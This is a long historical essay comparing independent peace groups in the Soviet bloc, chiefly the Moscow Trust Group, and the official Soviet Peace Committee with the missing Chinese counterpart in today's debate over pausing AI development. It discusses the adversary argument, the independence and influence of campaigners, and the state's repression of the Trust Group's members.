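# Independent peace groups in the Soviet bloc and the missing counterpart in China's AI debate

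## Why campaigners for restraint are asked about the other side

People who campaign for restraint in an arms race, or in a race to build a powerful technology, nearly always live on one side of it. They can lobby their own government, vote against it and protest, but they can't put the same pressure on the rival government. So their opponents ask who is campaigning for restraint on the other side. In the 1980s the question was about the Soviet Union, where the ruling Communist Party ran a large official peace committee and a handful of people tried to organize independently while the police watched them. In 2026 it is about China and artificial intelligence (AI).

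Campaigners for restraint are asked about the other side because of the adversary argument, the objection that restraint at home only helps a rival state that will not restrain itself. A person can believe that nuclear war or runaway AI would be a catastrophe and still conclude that their own country has to keep racing. In reply, campaigners would like to be able to point to a counterpart, meaning a person, group or body of opinion inside the rival state that visibly supports the same restraint.

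### The argument about China

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, wrote down the reasoning he often hears when he talks to people about AI safety. It runs roughly as follows:

1. America must slow AI development before it builds a machine that escapes human control.
2. America cannot slow down unless China does.
3. China will not slow down.
4. Therefore America cannot slow down.

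The conclusion follows from lines 2 and 3 alone. Line 1 only establishes what is at stake, which is why the argument troubles people who take the danger seriously.

Line 2 rests on a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries would be better off if both held back, yet each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Matt Sheehan, who studies China at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, told Derek Thompson that this dynamic is real. But he had doubts about a claim that usually accompanies it, that superintelligence (AI that would far exceed human ability at nearly all mental tasks) would give its first owner a "decisive strategic advantage". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has argued that a China with superintelligence could disable America's cyber and nuclear forces and keep the country in permanent subservience. According to Sheehan, specialists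 in nuclear security find that very hard to accept. The disagreement matters because the harm from slowing down alone depends on how much the rival gains by getting ahead, and if the loser of the race can recover, a country can risk some restraint on its own.

Line 3 is a statement of fact about China, and Thompson complained that the people who rely on it keep telling him they are not China experts. The experts he then consulted did not all agree about China. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics thinks Chinese firms are more serious about building human-level AI than most observers believe. He also says they see themselves as fast followers who can build on American work on security and on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Such firms arguably have little reason to slow down on their own, but their speed depends partly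 on how fast the leader moves.

Many Americans are likely to be receptive to the adversary argument, though opinion is divided. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults in which 36% said China was more advanced in AI, 12% said the United States was, and 33% were not sure. In the same survey, 43% thought it extremely or very important that their country lead the world in AI, while 22% thought it mattered little or not at all.

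Most AI campaigners reply that they never asked America to stop alone. PauseAI, a volunteer group that wants to halt development of the most powerful systems, says in its *FAQ* that it is primarily asking for an international pause under a treaty, which China would have to sign too. In Astral Codex Ten's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter keeps proposing a mutual agreement with inspections, while an opponent keeps attacking a unilateral pause. But even the supporter concedes that China might refuse to sign, or might sign and then cheat. Asking for a treaty therefore answers line 2 but not line 3.

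That gap was visible in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public warning about the race to superintelligence, and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) thought the debate still lacked a way to frighten the sceptics and a way to frighten China.

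### The argument about the Soviet Union

The Cold War version of this question took shape around NATO's decision on 12 December 1979 to station 572 American medium-range nuclear missiles (464 cruise missiles and 108 Pershing IIs) in five West European countries from 1983. NATO described this as a response to the SS-20s, the medium-range missiles that the Soviet Union was already deploying, and offered to cancel the plan if Moscow withdrew them all. Patrick Burke (2004), in *European Nuclear Disarmament*, a history of one of the campaigns that followed, treats the decision as the catalyst for the protests that brought huge crowds into West European capitals in the autumns of 1981 and 1983.

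Burke worked for that campaign in the 1980s, and he readily grants that the protesters aimed above all at the United States and NATO. Critics seized on this. Pavel Litvinov, a Soviet dissident in exile, said in a discussion printed by Partisan Review (1983) that only the American government would feel the pressure of the American peace movement, since no peace movement was possible in the Soviet Union. (By the time his remark appeared, one small independent body, the Trust Group, had existed in Moscow for about a year.)

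The Coalition for Peace Through Security, a British group that opposed the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), set out its argument in a 1982 press sheet, now in the Reagan Library's *Nuclear Freeze (10 of 16)* folder. The coalition argued that the better CND did, the less reason Moscow had to bargain away its SS-20 missiles, because it could expect protest to keep the Western missiles out without any Soviet concession. One can accept this argument without thinking the protesters were dishonest or duped.

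Others did think the campaigners were duped. The exiled dissident Vladimir Bukovsky (1982), in *The Peace Movement and the USSR*, found it a strange coincidence that the movement first appeared in the countries due to receive new missiles. A more ordinary explanation is that people protest against weapons they expect to be based near them. Two of the earliest British groups that Burke lists formed around airbases in Suffolk and Oxfordshire because local people wrongly thought cruise missiles were coming there.

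The charge of one-sidedness also came from the left, with some evidence. The British journalist Paul Anderson, in *Staying Alive Is Not Enough*, compared two London demonstrations in 1982. A quarter of a million people turned out for CND in Hyde Park. A week later, 2,000 people, most of them Polish émigrés, demonstrated to mark six months of martial law in Poland.

American campaigners tried to answer the objection by addressing their demand to both sides. The historian Lawrence Wittner writes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that several peace groups were already promoting a halt to American nuclear weapons production when the researcher Randall Forsberg told them, in December 1979, to make it bilateral. She said most Americans would then agree with them. The result was the nuclear freeze campaign, which asked both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.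 Most Americans did agree, but President Ronald Reagan still told a press conference in November 1982 that "foreign agents" had helped to instigate the campaign.

### Détente between citizens

European campaigners were more ambitious and tried to find allies in the Soviet bloc. They came from the nonaligned peace movement, which opposed the nuclear weapons of both blocs in the 1980s. According to Burke, most Western peace groups belonged to this movement, but many of its members doubted that talking to independent groups in the East was worthwhile.

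The founding text of European Nuclear Disarmament (END) was an appeal launched at the House of Commons on 28 April 1980. The English historian E. P. Thompson wrote the first draft, and several people revised it, including Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biochemist whose government had stripped him of his citizenship. The appeal, reproduced in the Bertrand Russell Peace Foundation's *European Nuclear Disarmament*, blamed both East and West for the arms race: "Guilt lies squarely upon both parties." It asked the Soviet Union to stop producing the SS-20 missile and the United States to abandon cruise and Pershing II missiles, as steps towards a Europe free of nuclear weapons "from Poland to Portugal".

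The appeal answered the charge of bias on paper by naming both sides' missiles, but it also made a commitment that was much harder to keep. The signatories promised to defend the right of all citizens, "East or West", to join the campaign, and wrote that people must learn to be loyal "not to 'East' or 'West', but to each other". Everyone who signed took on an obligation to people living under Communist governments, most of whom could not safely sign such an appeal.

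E. P. Thompson gave the reasoning in a lecture in November 1981. Thompson (1982) argued in *Beyond the Cold War* that the Cold War had outlived its causes and continued because ruling groups on both sides needed it. An outside enemy justified their military spending and let them treat critics at home as the enemy's friends. Hardliners on each side also gave hardliners on the other evidence for their claims. As a result, people who worked for freedom in the East looked like Western agents, and people who worked for peace in the West looked like Soviet dupes.

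Governments had tried détente, an easing of tension, in the 1970s, but he saw it as a bargain between leaders that left both blocs intact. He did not expect leaders to dismantle the blocs that kept them in power. He sought instead "a detente of peoples rather than states", in which the Western peace movement and the Eastern movements for freedom would treat each other as natural allies. Burke points out that this was partly tactical. Opponents could easily dismiss a movement in only one half of Europe as a tool of the other half, but that accusation would sound foolish if the movement existed in both.

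Thompson knew of at least one of the idea's weak points. Between the lecture and its publication, the Polish government imposed martial law and suppressed the independent trade union Solidarity. He added a note admitting that readers might think this refuted his more hopeful passages, and wrote, "I am uncertain."

Thompson's alliance paired peace in the West with freedom in the East, but people who want freedom do not necessarily want disarmament, so a dissident is not automatically a counterpart for a peace campaigner. Civilresistance.info's *Autonomous Peace Protest in the Soviet Bloc up to 1989* records that many opponents of Communist rule cared mainly about political change and national autonomy, and distrusted Western campaigns against NATO. Zhores Medvedev and his brother Roy, a historian who had stayed in Moscow, wrote a friendly but critical reply to Thompson, *The USSR and the Arms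 Race*. It warned that even people inside the Soviet Union who sincerely wanted peace, whom it distinguished from the official bodies, would not accept much of his case.

END's supporters never agreed on whom to talk to. Some dealt mostly with official peace committees, others mostly with independent groups, and the British END group tried to do both. Burke concludes that no movement spanning the two blocs emerged. The contacts produced a network whose members slowly found some common political ground.

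### Four questions about a counterpart

Whether campaigners need a counterpart at all is a separate dispute. When they claim to have found one, it helps to ask whether it is independent, whether outsiders can see it, whether it speaks for anyone, and whether it can reach those who decide. The American freeze campaign is a useful comparison because it operated in a country where all four questions are fairly easy to answer.

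An independent group is one that the state did not found and does not fund or direct, and whose positions can differ from the state's. The last condition matters most to a sceptic, who learns little from hearing a citizen repeat the government's line. Independence from the rival state also matters. Reagan said the freeze campaign lacked it, but an FBI report declassified in March 1983 confirmed that the bureau had no evidence of Soviet direction.

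The freeze campaign was highly visible, drawing nearly a million people to its New York rally on 12 June 1982. Litvinov told of some young people from England who went to Moscow and tried to hold small peace demonstrations. The authorities immediately cut them off from the public and quickly deported them. "Nobody even heard about them," he said, though he had heard about them himself in America. A protest can be known abroad even if people on the street where it took place never heard of it, and foreign campaigners looking for a counterpart may not notice this.

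A group's public support can be measured if the country allows it. Support for the freeze averaged 72% across five polls in 1983, and in the autumn of 1982 voters approved it in nine of the ten states that held a referendum on it. The campaign could also draw on a dense civil society, meaning the associations, unions, media, lawyers and campaign groups that can organise without the state's direction. Churches, 25 national labour unions and more than 370 city councils endorsed the freeze. Without such polls, votes and independent organisations, it is hard to tell whether a group has only fifteen members because nobody else cares or because others are afraid to join.

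The campaign also appears to have reached those who decide. Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, later told Wittner that he had chaired a group from the CIA, the Pentagon, the State Department and other agencies to counter it, and governments do not usually make that effort against people they can ignore. But a movement can meet all four criteria and still not get what it asks for. The Senate rejected the freeze resolution, Reagan won re-election, and his administration never negotiated a freeze, although Wittner credits the campaign with pushing Reagan towards arms control.

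In a one-party state, a group's independence and its influence on the government tend to conflict. Ministers may listen to a scientist in a state institute because they trust him to stay within limits. A group that the police harass has shown its independence, but in doing so it has usually lost any chance of being heard by ministers.

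## The Soviet Peace Committee

The Soviet Peace Committee never had trouble reaching people in power. Yevgeny Fyodorov, the polar explorer who led it until 1981, was a friend of the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev. His successor, Yuri Zhukov, was a commentator for the party newspaper Pravda and a deputy in the Supreme Soviet, the national legislature. But the Committee had no independence, because it was an official peace committee, meaning one that a ruling Communist party sets up and directs. It lasted from August 1949 until the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

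Other countries in the Soviet bloc had similar committees. According to Burke, their job was to rally the population behind the state's foreign and defence policies and to deal with foreign peace groups on the state's behalf. In the 1980s they also tried to get Western peace movements to campaign for what the Soviet bloc wanted. Nobody expected them to press their own governments to change their policies.

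### Who ran it and who paid

The Committee belonged to the World Peace Council, an international body of official committees and sympathetic groups from elsewhere. The Council grew out of congresses in 1949 and took its final form at a meeting in Warsaw in November 1950, which the Polish Institute of National Remembrance covers in *Warsaw event of the communists of the world*. Its best-known campaign, the Stockholm Appeal of 1950, was for a complete ban on atomic weapons, when the United States had many more of them than the Soviet Union. The Council was much gentler with Moscow. In 1956 it condemned the attack on Egypt over the Suez Canal but not the Soviet invasion of Hungary.

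Western governments treated the Council as an arm of the Soviet state. The US State Department's *World Peace Council* (1982) reports that France expelled it from Paris in 1951 for "fifth column activities" and that Austria banned it in 1957. It continued to operate in Vienna under the name of another institute until it moved to Helsinki in 1968.

The chain of command ran through the International Department of the party's Central Committee, under Boris Ponomarev. Herbert Romerstein wrote in *The World Peace Council and Soviet "Active Measures"* that this department controlled both the Council and the foreign Communist parties that staffed many of its national branches. A sceptical reader might discount his account, because Romerstein worked for the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives and wrote the pamphlet for a private foundation that promoted American intelligence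 work.

The party's own files are harder to discount. The Bukovsky Archive's *CPSU and Peace Propaganda*, an index of internal party documents, lists decisions by the Secretariat, the office that ran the party's daily business. In November 1979 the Secretariat dealt with transport for 400 of the Committee's foreign delegates. In July 1980 it considered sending a Committee delegation to a disarmament conference in Japan. Between those dates, the Committee asked the Secretariat for permission to renovate its building for 700,000 roubles. An organisation this dependent on the party was unlikely to disagree with it about missiles.

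Marion Kerans, one of ten Canadian delegates who toured the Soviet Union in May 1987, had assumed that the government was paying for part of the trip. In *The Soviet Peace Fund* (1987) she reported learning that the money came from a public fund that raised 400 million roubles a year. Workers commonly gave a day's wages, and schoolchildren sold handmade toys. Her Committee hosts said all the gifts were voluntary, though she suspected social pressure like that of an office charity collection. Bukovsky, a hostile witness, wrote in the Bukovsky Archive's *Pages of Shame* that every citizen had to pay.

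They also disagreed about where the money went. The Canadians heard that the fund existed chiefly for humanitarian aid. Bukovsky estimated from official Soviet publications that about a third of it went to peace organisations and events in the West, though he called his calculation very rough. The fund did not account to its donors "rouble for rouble", so outsiders could not settle the matter. The Heritage Foundation's *At the U.N., Soviet Fronts Pose As Nongovernmental Organizations* cites a congressional report of February 1980 that put Soviet subsidies to the World Peace Council at $50 million for 1979. The party index doesn't confirm that sum, but it records a September 1978 decision on financial aid to the Council. Even if donors gave willingly, the Committee was not independent, because the party decided what it did.

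### Eighty million supporters

The Committee was small. Jean Stead, a Guardian journalist who travelled through the Soviet Union with a Scandinavian peace march in July 1982, counted 450 members and more than 100 local committees. In Stead and Grunberg's *Moscow Independent Peace Group* (1982), she described membership as a comfortable honour for cosmonauts, explorers, actors and writers until 1979, when the authorities decided to give the Committee a more active role in international politics. It then helped found a research council on disarmament with the Academy of Sciences.

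Much larger numbers appeared in Soviet publicity. In *Squashing the peaceniks*, an article for the British magazine The Spectator, Bohdan Nahaylo (1983) mentions an "80-million strong" Committee. But Kerans learned that individuals could not join. A school elected nine to eleven members to a local support committee, and a large factory elected 17 to 25. The organisation presumably counted the 80 million through their schools and workplaces, whether or not they were interested in disarmament.

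Zhukov also told END's London group that over 60 million people had attended more than 20,000 rallies and meetings in May and June 1982. Mikhail Ostrovsky, a dental technician who had just left the Soviet Union after joining an independent peace group, told The New Yorker that people could take part in such rallies only by invitation and could not refuse one. When Soviet television briefly showed a Western march, he was amazed that the demonstrators had made their own signs.

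The demands at these rallies closely matched government policy. On 1 October 1983 a large crowd demonstrated in Moscow against NATO's new missiles. In a letter to Bruce Kent, CND's general secretary, E. Silin (1983) put the crowd at 800,000, which the Wilson Center, the letter's publisher, calls highly exaggerated. According to the declaration he enclosed, the participants supported the course of "our party and the state" and wanted the government to take "effective countermeasures" if NATO went ahead. In a letter to CND members, Zhukov likened the event to the demonstrations in Western Europe, although the crowd in Moscow was asking its government to respond in kind and not, like the Western marchers, to give up weapons.

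Two months later the Committee had to defend a change of policy. In March 1982 the Soviet Union had stopped deploying SS-20 missiles in its European part, but the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, cancelled this moratorium in November 1983 as NATO's missiles began to arrive. In a December letter to Kent, Zhukov (1983) wrote that Soviet peace supporters had actively backed the moratorium and that the Soviet people unanimously supported Andropov's statement cancelling it. If the Committee would have praised either decision, Kent could not tell from its praise for the moratorium whether Soviet citizens wanted fewer missiles.

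### Why protest belonged only in the West

Soviet officials had a worked-out answer to people who asked why nobody protested against Soviet weapons. In August 1983 the weekly Literaturnaya Gazeta printed an exchange between a British academic, Gabriel Horn, and Yevgeny Primakov, the Committee's first deputy chairman. As Nahaylo reports, Horn wanted to know where the Soviet Union's Greenham Common was. (Greenham Common was the air base in southern England where women had set up a camp to oppose cruise missiles.)

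Primakov replied that the West needed protest movements because its governments were preparing for a new war. He said the Soviet government "reflects the true aspirations of the Soviet peoples", so it had the same goals as the peace movement, and a Soviet peace movement could not mean a struggle against government policy. He also hinted that the few independent campaigners did not represent public opinion.

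The reasoning makes sense if Soviet policy expressed what the people wanted, but neither Primakov nor Horn could check this because the party allowed no free elections, independent polls or opposition newspapers. Zhukov argued similarly when he told END's London group that his movement was "fully independent", pointing out that an all-Union peace conference had elected the Committee. The party index shows that the Secretariat settled the logistics and organisation of such a conference in November 1979.

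Primakov was probably right that most Soviet citizens dreaded war. Stead saw older people weep at the marchers' banners, nearly four decades after a war that had killed 20 million of their compatriots. Ostrovsky, who had no reason to flatter the authorities, agreed that people genuinely longed for peace, and added that the memory of invasion also made them support a large defence programme. A family in Leningrad told one of the marchers that they were happy to demonstrate for peace, but that people cared much more about food and an easier life than about getting rid of the SS-20s. None of this shows that people approved of Soviet missile policy, which most had never heard anyone criticise in public.

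### The leaflets of 1962 and the letter of 1982

The Committee faced criticism of its government in July 1962, when the World Peace Council held a disarmament congress in Moscow, and its reaction is one way to judge its independence. According to the Marx Memorial Library's *World Congress on General Disarmament and Peace*, the scientist J. D. Bernal called the congress at a time of renewed nuclear testing worldwide. The Soviet Union had resumed atmospheric testing in 1961, and the Council had issued a statement justifying it. Time magazine reported that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev addressed 2,000 delegates from 100 countries and quoted Longfellow on burying war clubs.

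Some of the British visitors belonged to the Committee of 100, a group that used civil disobedience against nuclear weapons. They had a leaflet in Russian, "Against All Bombs", which survives in MayDay Rooms' *For Peace! Looking Inwards*. The Soviet Peace Committee objected strongly to criticism of the Soviet tests and threatened to deport activists who wanted to hand out leaflets. The British group handed out its leaflet in Moscow anyway. The Soviet hosts had some reason to expect trouble, since Ken Weller, who convened the subcommittee behind the leaflet, had helped to occupy the Soviet embassy in London the previous autumn. But a voluntary association has no power to deport anyone, so the threat suggests that the Committee worked closely with the state. After the congress, forty nonaligned organisations decided to form their own international federation, without Soviet delegates.

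Twenty years later Zhukov reacted much the same way to END. In December 1982 he sent an open letter to Western peace movements about a convention that END's supporters were planning in West Berlin for May 1983. According to Burke, he wrote that Soviet organisations would gladly help prepare the convention but could not accept its platform, the END appeal, because the appeal blamed both blocs for the arms race. He accused the organisers of deliberately trying to disorient the anti-war movement and conceal the aggressive policy of the United States and NATO. He also objected to their ties with unofficial peace groups in Eastern Europe, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *West European and Soviet peace movements wage war of words*.

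Ken Coates of the Bertrand Russell Peace Foundation, one of the bodies Zhukov had attacked, answered that only a truly nonaligned movement could win enough support in the West to stop NATO's missiles. Claude Bourdet, who led a French disarmament group, reminded Zhukov that Western campaigners had no part in organising Soviet-backed meetings either. Coates's reply is more telling because it gave Zhukov, who also wanted to stop the missiles, a practical reason to tolerate END. A committee that cared only about that goal might have overlooked END's criticism of the SS-20s, but Zhukov would not. His letter may even have helped END, because Western officials had been accusing disarmament groups of links with the Soviet bloc, and now a leading Soviet official was accusing END of working for NATO.

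The Hungarian Peace Council turned down an invitation to the same convention in a far friendlier letter that listed positions it shared with Western groups. Hungary was then the more liberal state, and Burke finds that in several countries the official committee's manner towards END reflected how much freedom the regime allowed at home.

### How much the KGB mattered

Critics often said that both the party and the KGB, the Soviet security service, were behind the Committee. The historian Irina Gordeeva, in *Peace Movement in the Late USSR*, describes the official peace organisations as controlled by the party, the government and the KGB. Romerstein gives the example of Ivan Kovalenko, who attended a 1970 conference on Vietnam in Stockholm with a delegation from the Soviet Peace Fund. An American book on the KGB had identified Kovalenko as a KGB officer. But Romerstein also cites a CIA directory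 that lists him as an official of the International Department, so his case is at least as good evidence of party control.

Much of the English-language material on the Committee comes from the American government or people who worked for it, and dates from the years when Washington was trying to get its missiles into Europe, so the details may be unreliable, particularly the sums of money. But the party's own records leave little doubt about the central claim that the Committee took direction from above. Which office in Moscow gave the orders hardly mattered to a Western campaigner looking for an independent partner.

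The evidence that Moscow also directed the Western protests is much weaker. Former KGB officers have given different accounts. Sergei Tretyakov said that the Committee funded and organised demonstrations in Europe against American bases. Oleg Gordievsky, who was secretly working for Britain, gave evidence in the early 1980s that suggested that the KGB had little effective contact with the British peace movement.

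### What Western visitors could learn

Besides issuing declarations, the Committee met with Western campaigners, some of whom thought it was worth talking to. CND sent a delegation to Moscow in May 1982. In a letter to CND's chairwoman, Joan Ruddock, O. Kharkhardin (1982) thanked her for the exchange of views and promised to consider her proposals for further cooperation. Women from the Greenham campaign met the Committee a year later.

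The Scandinavian march of July 1982 was a more ambitious joint project. Zhukov had championed it while seeking the presidency, and five leading members of the Committee travelled with the marchers from Stockholm. The two sides easily agreed on slogans such as "No to Nuclear Weapons in Europe, East and West!", a demand that also appeared at the Moscow rally of October 1983. The route was harder to settle. The marchers wanted to end in Moscow, but the Soviet organisers said people would see this as a direct threat to the government, and the march went on to Minsk. Danielle Grunberg, a British participant, still considered it a breakthrough because Soviet people had never had the chance to see an independent peace march in their own country.

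END's members argued about such contacts throughout the decade. Pieta Monks warned that concern with human rights was increasing Soviet hostility, and she thought campaigners should not assume the Committee was unrepresentative of the population. John Keane thought dealing with official bodies contradicted END's commitment to negotiation between citizens. Most members still favoured the meetings. They wanted to change government policy and so had to speak to people connected with governments, and they hoped to plead for independent activists in trouble.

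This made sense as long as nobody mistook the officials for a counterpart. Westerners could learn from the Committee what the Soviet government wanted them to hear and what it would tolerate, as the dispute over the march's destination showed. But its officials would have defended government policy whatever they or the public thought, so they could not show whether anyone in the Soviet Union wanted Moscow to give up missiles.

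The change in the Committee's tone between 1984 and 1987 was a sign that Soviet policy was changing, though. Mary Kaldor, one of END's leading figures, remembered a 1984 meeting with the Committee in London as a "horrible discussion". In 1986 the Committee got new leaders and aligned itself with Mikhail Gorbachev's early reforms, and in May 1987 it received END in Moscow as official guests. Committee staff told the Canadians that month that they lobbied decision-makers for nuclear disarmament and that conventional forces were open to debate. But when the Canadians brought up the independent Trust Group, an official lost patience. "Who's against trust?" he said. "What they are doing sometimes undermines trust!"

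## The Moscow Trust Group, 1982 to 1989

The full name of the group that annoyed the Committee's official in May 1987 was the Group to Establish Trust between the USSR and the USA. Eleven people announced it on 4 June 1982 at a press conference in the Moscow flat of Sergei Batovrin, a 25-year-old artist whose father had been a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations. The others were mostly physicists, mathematicians, engineers and doctors.

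The founders invited reporters by word of mouth because they did not trust the telephone. John F. Burns of The New York Times, whose report Stead and Grunberg reprinted, gathered that the founders acted because they saw the Soviet Peace Committee as a foreign policy tool that could not bring disarmament closer. Even so, their emblem combined the Committee's dove with the Western ban-the-bomb sign. "We do not want to be a counterweight to the authorities," Batovrin said. Another founder, the engineer Vladimir Fleishgakker, admitted that they were issuing a challenge of a kind, since by Soviet tradition nobody gave an opinion until asked.

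The group grew out of two circles. One was a private seminar, running since the spring of 1980, in which Moscow scientists tried out mathematical methods on subjects such as mass psychology and war. The other was a set of friends who met at Batovrin's flat, many of them refuseniks, people whom the state had refused permission to emigrate. They had talked about forming a peace group through the winter, and they timed the announcement for the opening of a United Nations special session on disarmament.

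### The appeal and the proposals

The Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, an American government body that monitored human rights in the Soviet bloc, translated most of the group's papers into English. Its *Documents of the Soviet Groups to Establish Trust* (1984) opens with the appeal that the founders released on 4 June. The appeal said that politicians on both sides sincerely wanted peace but that their own interests and circumstances kept them from agreeing on serious arms cuts, so the public had to take part in the decisions. The founders wanted "four-sided" talks, in which ordinary Soviet and American citizens would take part on equal terms with the two governments.

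The appeal made five requests:

1. Anyone with an idea for mutual arms cuts or for building trust should send it to both governments and to independent peace groups.
2. Citizens of the two countries should form joint groups to sift these ideas and publicize the best ones.
3. Scientists should work out a common mathematical method for comparing the two sides' weapons.
4. Politicians and the press should stop accusing the other side of planning a nuclear attack.
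5. The two governments should publish a joint bulletin on disarmament, guarantee its distribution in both countries, and let independent groups print uncensored material in it.

The last request was the boldest, since granting it would have broken the Soviet state's monopoly on publishing. The rest of the text was cautious. Unlike END's appeal, it accused neither side and named no weapon.

By the end of June the group had a list of 27 suggestions from Soviet citizens. The best known was that Soviet and American families, including those of political leaders, should exchange children during the school holidays, on the theory that nobody would launch missiles at a city where his own child was staying. Other suggestions included televised debates in which viewers could telephone questions to the other country's politicians, a marriage bureau, a ban on war toys, and an independent commission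 to poll both populations. One citizen complained that a person on the average Soviet wage had to work seven hours to pay for a minute's telephone call abroad. When an interviewer told Mark Reitman, a mathematician who joined that summer, that some of these ideas were trivial, he agreed and said trivial things were easier to carry out than grand ones.

The scientists kept their seminar going. Reitman built a simple model that divides the risk of war into two parts. The risk of an accidental war rises in proportion to the number of weapons, N, and the risk of a deliberate attack falls as N rises, because a well-armed country is harder to attack. The total risk is aN + b/N, where a and b are constants, and it is lowest when N equals the square root of b/a. Reitman concluded that existing arsenals were far above this level. He admitted that he lacked the data to finish the calculation, and without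 values for a and b the conclusion is only a guess.

Two other members of the seminar scored the hostile language in political texts from 1967 to 1982. They found that hostility in Pravda jumped on 13 December 1981, when martial law began in Poland, but mainly in articles about other subjects, such as China. They also thought the long rise in tension since the end of 1979 might be connected to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December. With only two scorers, the numbers are weak evidence. But the two members treated the party's newspaper as a possible source of international tension, which the Peace Committee never did.

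The group's position on weapons became more specific over time. In June 1982 it called for an immediate end to nuclear tests. In January 1983 Batovrin said that he opposed the American MX missile and any other new intercontinental missile "in the West or East", and that both military blocs should dissolve. In May 1983 the group proposed a two-year freeze on nuclear weapons in Europe while the two sides carried out a large programme of exchanges. Its most daring proposal, in August 1984, was that both superpowers withdraw their troops from all foreign territory, after which any that remained would count as an armed intervention. The Group for Establishing Trust's *Return Address* (1984), a bulletin that Batovrin edited in New York after leaving the Soviet Union, printed the proposal. At the time, Soviet troops were fighting in Afghanistan and stationed across Eastern Europe.

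The group wanted all of this to be mutual and never asked Moscow to disarm first. According to Reitman, asking would have been dangerous, because Soviet law treated any call to weaken the country's military as treason, which could be punished by death. He also did not want Moscow to disarm first, because he thought the Soviet Union needed some nuclear weapons with China next door. A Western campaigner could truthfully say that some people in Moscow wanted both sides to stop the arms race, but could not call them a Soviet version of the unilateralists in CND.

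### Why the members said they were not dissidents

The members insisted that they were not dissidents. In November 1982 they told the Supreme Soviet that all their proposals were "in complete conformity" with the government's own peace initiatives. They liked to quote Article 69 of the Soviet constitution, which made it every citizen's duty to help strengthen peace. When an investigator told Reitman about a 1932 decree on forming organizations, Reitman answered that it banned only bodies that defended people's political or economic rights, and that the Trust Group had no political goals.

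This was obviously partly self-protection, but the members also seem to have meant it. Olga Medvedkova, a geographer at the Academy of Sciences who became one of the group's main spokespeople, told Grunberg that they had at first thought the police were acting on a misunderstanding. "It is difficult to live only the official way," she said. After reaching safety in New York, Mikhail Ostrovsky said that the founders had not seen themselves as a human rights movement, but that in the Soviet Union nobody could work for peace without rights, so the two causes were inseparable.

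### How the state responded

Nearly everything known about the state's treatment of the group comes from the members' own statements, which sometimes disagree about dates and include some accusations that nobody could prove. For example, two members believed the security services had loosened a wheel on their car, because men who had been following them were parked nearby when it came off. The main events are better established, because foreign reporters or Soviet officials confirmed several of them.

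The police first called on 8 June, four days after the press conference. On 11 June three men forced their way into Fleishgakker's flat and took him to a prosecutor's office, where an official read out a warning that the group's actions were illegal and provocative and discredited the government's peace campaign. Fleishgakker asked which law he had broken and got no answer. One of the policemen told him that the people would campaign for peace without any "Fleishgakkers", a name he pronounced as if it meant "Jews". NZPA-Reuter's *K.G.B. clamps down on group* reports that most of the members received similar warnings and that police held the mathematician Sergei Rozenoer for 36 hours in Batovrin's flat.

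The authorities then put members under house arrest, with no paperwork and no basis in Soviet law. Plainclothes men stood outside a flat and turned the occupant back whenever he tried to leave. Batovrin was confined for about a month and Fleishgakker for 22 days, including the day of the local elections, when the men stopped him from voting. The telephone exchange also disconnected the phones of members who had invited the public to ring them with peace proposals. By 4 July the group had counted 90 days of house arrest among its supporters and 35 "intimidating discussions" with its eleven founders.

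In mid-July the Scandinavian women's peace march was on its way to Moscow. On the 16th, two professors in the Trust Group, the geographer Yuri Medvedkov (Medvedkova's husband) and the physicist Yuri Khronopulo, noticed three people following them and asked the police for help. They said the duty officer first told them he had nothing against them, then charged them a few hours later with grabbing people at a bus stop. A judge gave them 15 days in jail for hooliganism, so they missed the march. Zhukov confirmed the sentence in a telegram to END, but said they had beaten a woman on a bus. A member of his Committee told the marchers that one professor had hit a conductor.

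On 5 August the members hung 88 of Batovrin's anti-war paintings in the Medvedkovs' flat for an exhibition in memory of Hiroshima. KGB officers kept the foreign reporters out and took the paintings away. The next day police took Batovrin to an army recruiting office, supposedly for avoiding military service, although he had an exemption on psychiatric grounds. From there they sent him to a psychiatric hospital, where the staff gave him depressants against his will. According to the group, the deputy chief physician told him that his peace work was a symptom of illness and that "only the Soviet government, you know, can campaign for peace". The hospital released him after a month. Western peace organizations had protested to Brezhnev, and END thought the protests might have helped.

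The state rarely prosecuted members for campaigning. It threatened them instead with charges of hooliganism or, often after getting them fired, vagrancy. Oleg Radzinsky, a literature teacher, lost his job within days of joining, and the KGB arrested him in October 1982. At his trial a year later, the prosecution used an unpublished short story and an unfinished script, which he had shown to his wife and his best friend, along with remarks that people claimed to remember from an archaeological dig five years earlier. The court convicted him of anti-Soviet agitation and sentenced him to a year in prison and five years of internal exile. Officials could therefore keep saying, as Zhukov did in his telegram, that nobody in the peace movement had ever been arrested.

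The clearest exception was in Siberia. Aleksandr Shatravka, a 32-year-old worker, had gone to the Tyumen region to harvest pine resin. In July 1982 he and a workmate, Vladimir Mishchenko, asked workers at a timber plant to sign a text based on the Moscow appeal. They got 15 signatures before the police searched their luggage and arrested them. A security officer then questioned the signatories, and some withdrew. One worker, Aleksandr Petrenko, refused even when the officer handcuffed him and drove him away for interrogation.

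Shatravka and Mishchenko were charged with slandering the Soviet system, so at their trial in April 1983 the prosecution had to show that the appeal itself was slanderous, and it turned to academics to do so. Crisis Magazine's *Independent Soviet Peace Movement* names a philosophy professor and the head of historical materialism at Ural State University among those who submitted a legal evaluation of the appeal. The rector of Tyumen State University and his dean of history submitted a second assessment. The appeal's even-handedness was probably its most offensive feature by the standards of official doctrine, since it said that both governments wanted peace and bore the main responsibility for keeping it.

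Shatravka received three years in a labour camp. In a letter that reached the group in August 1984, he wrote that guards and favoured prisoners in his camp in Kazakhstan had beaten him repeatedly, often because he could not make six vegetable nets in a shift. He stabbed himself that May after one of these beatings and spent the next 15 days in a punishment cell.

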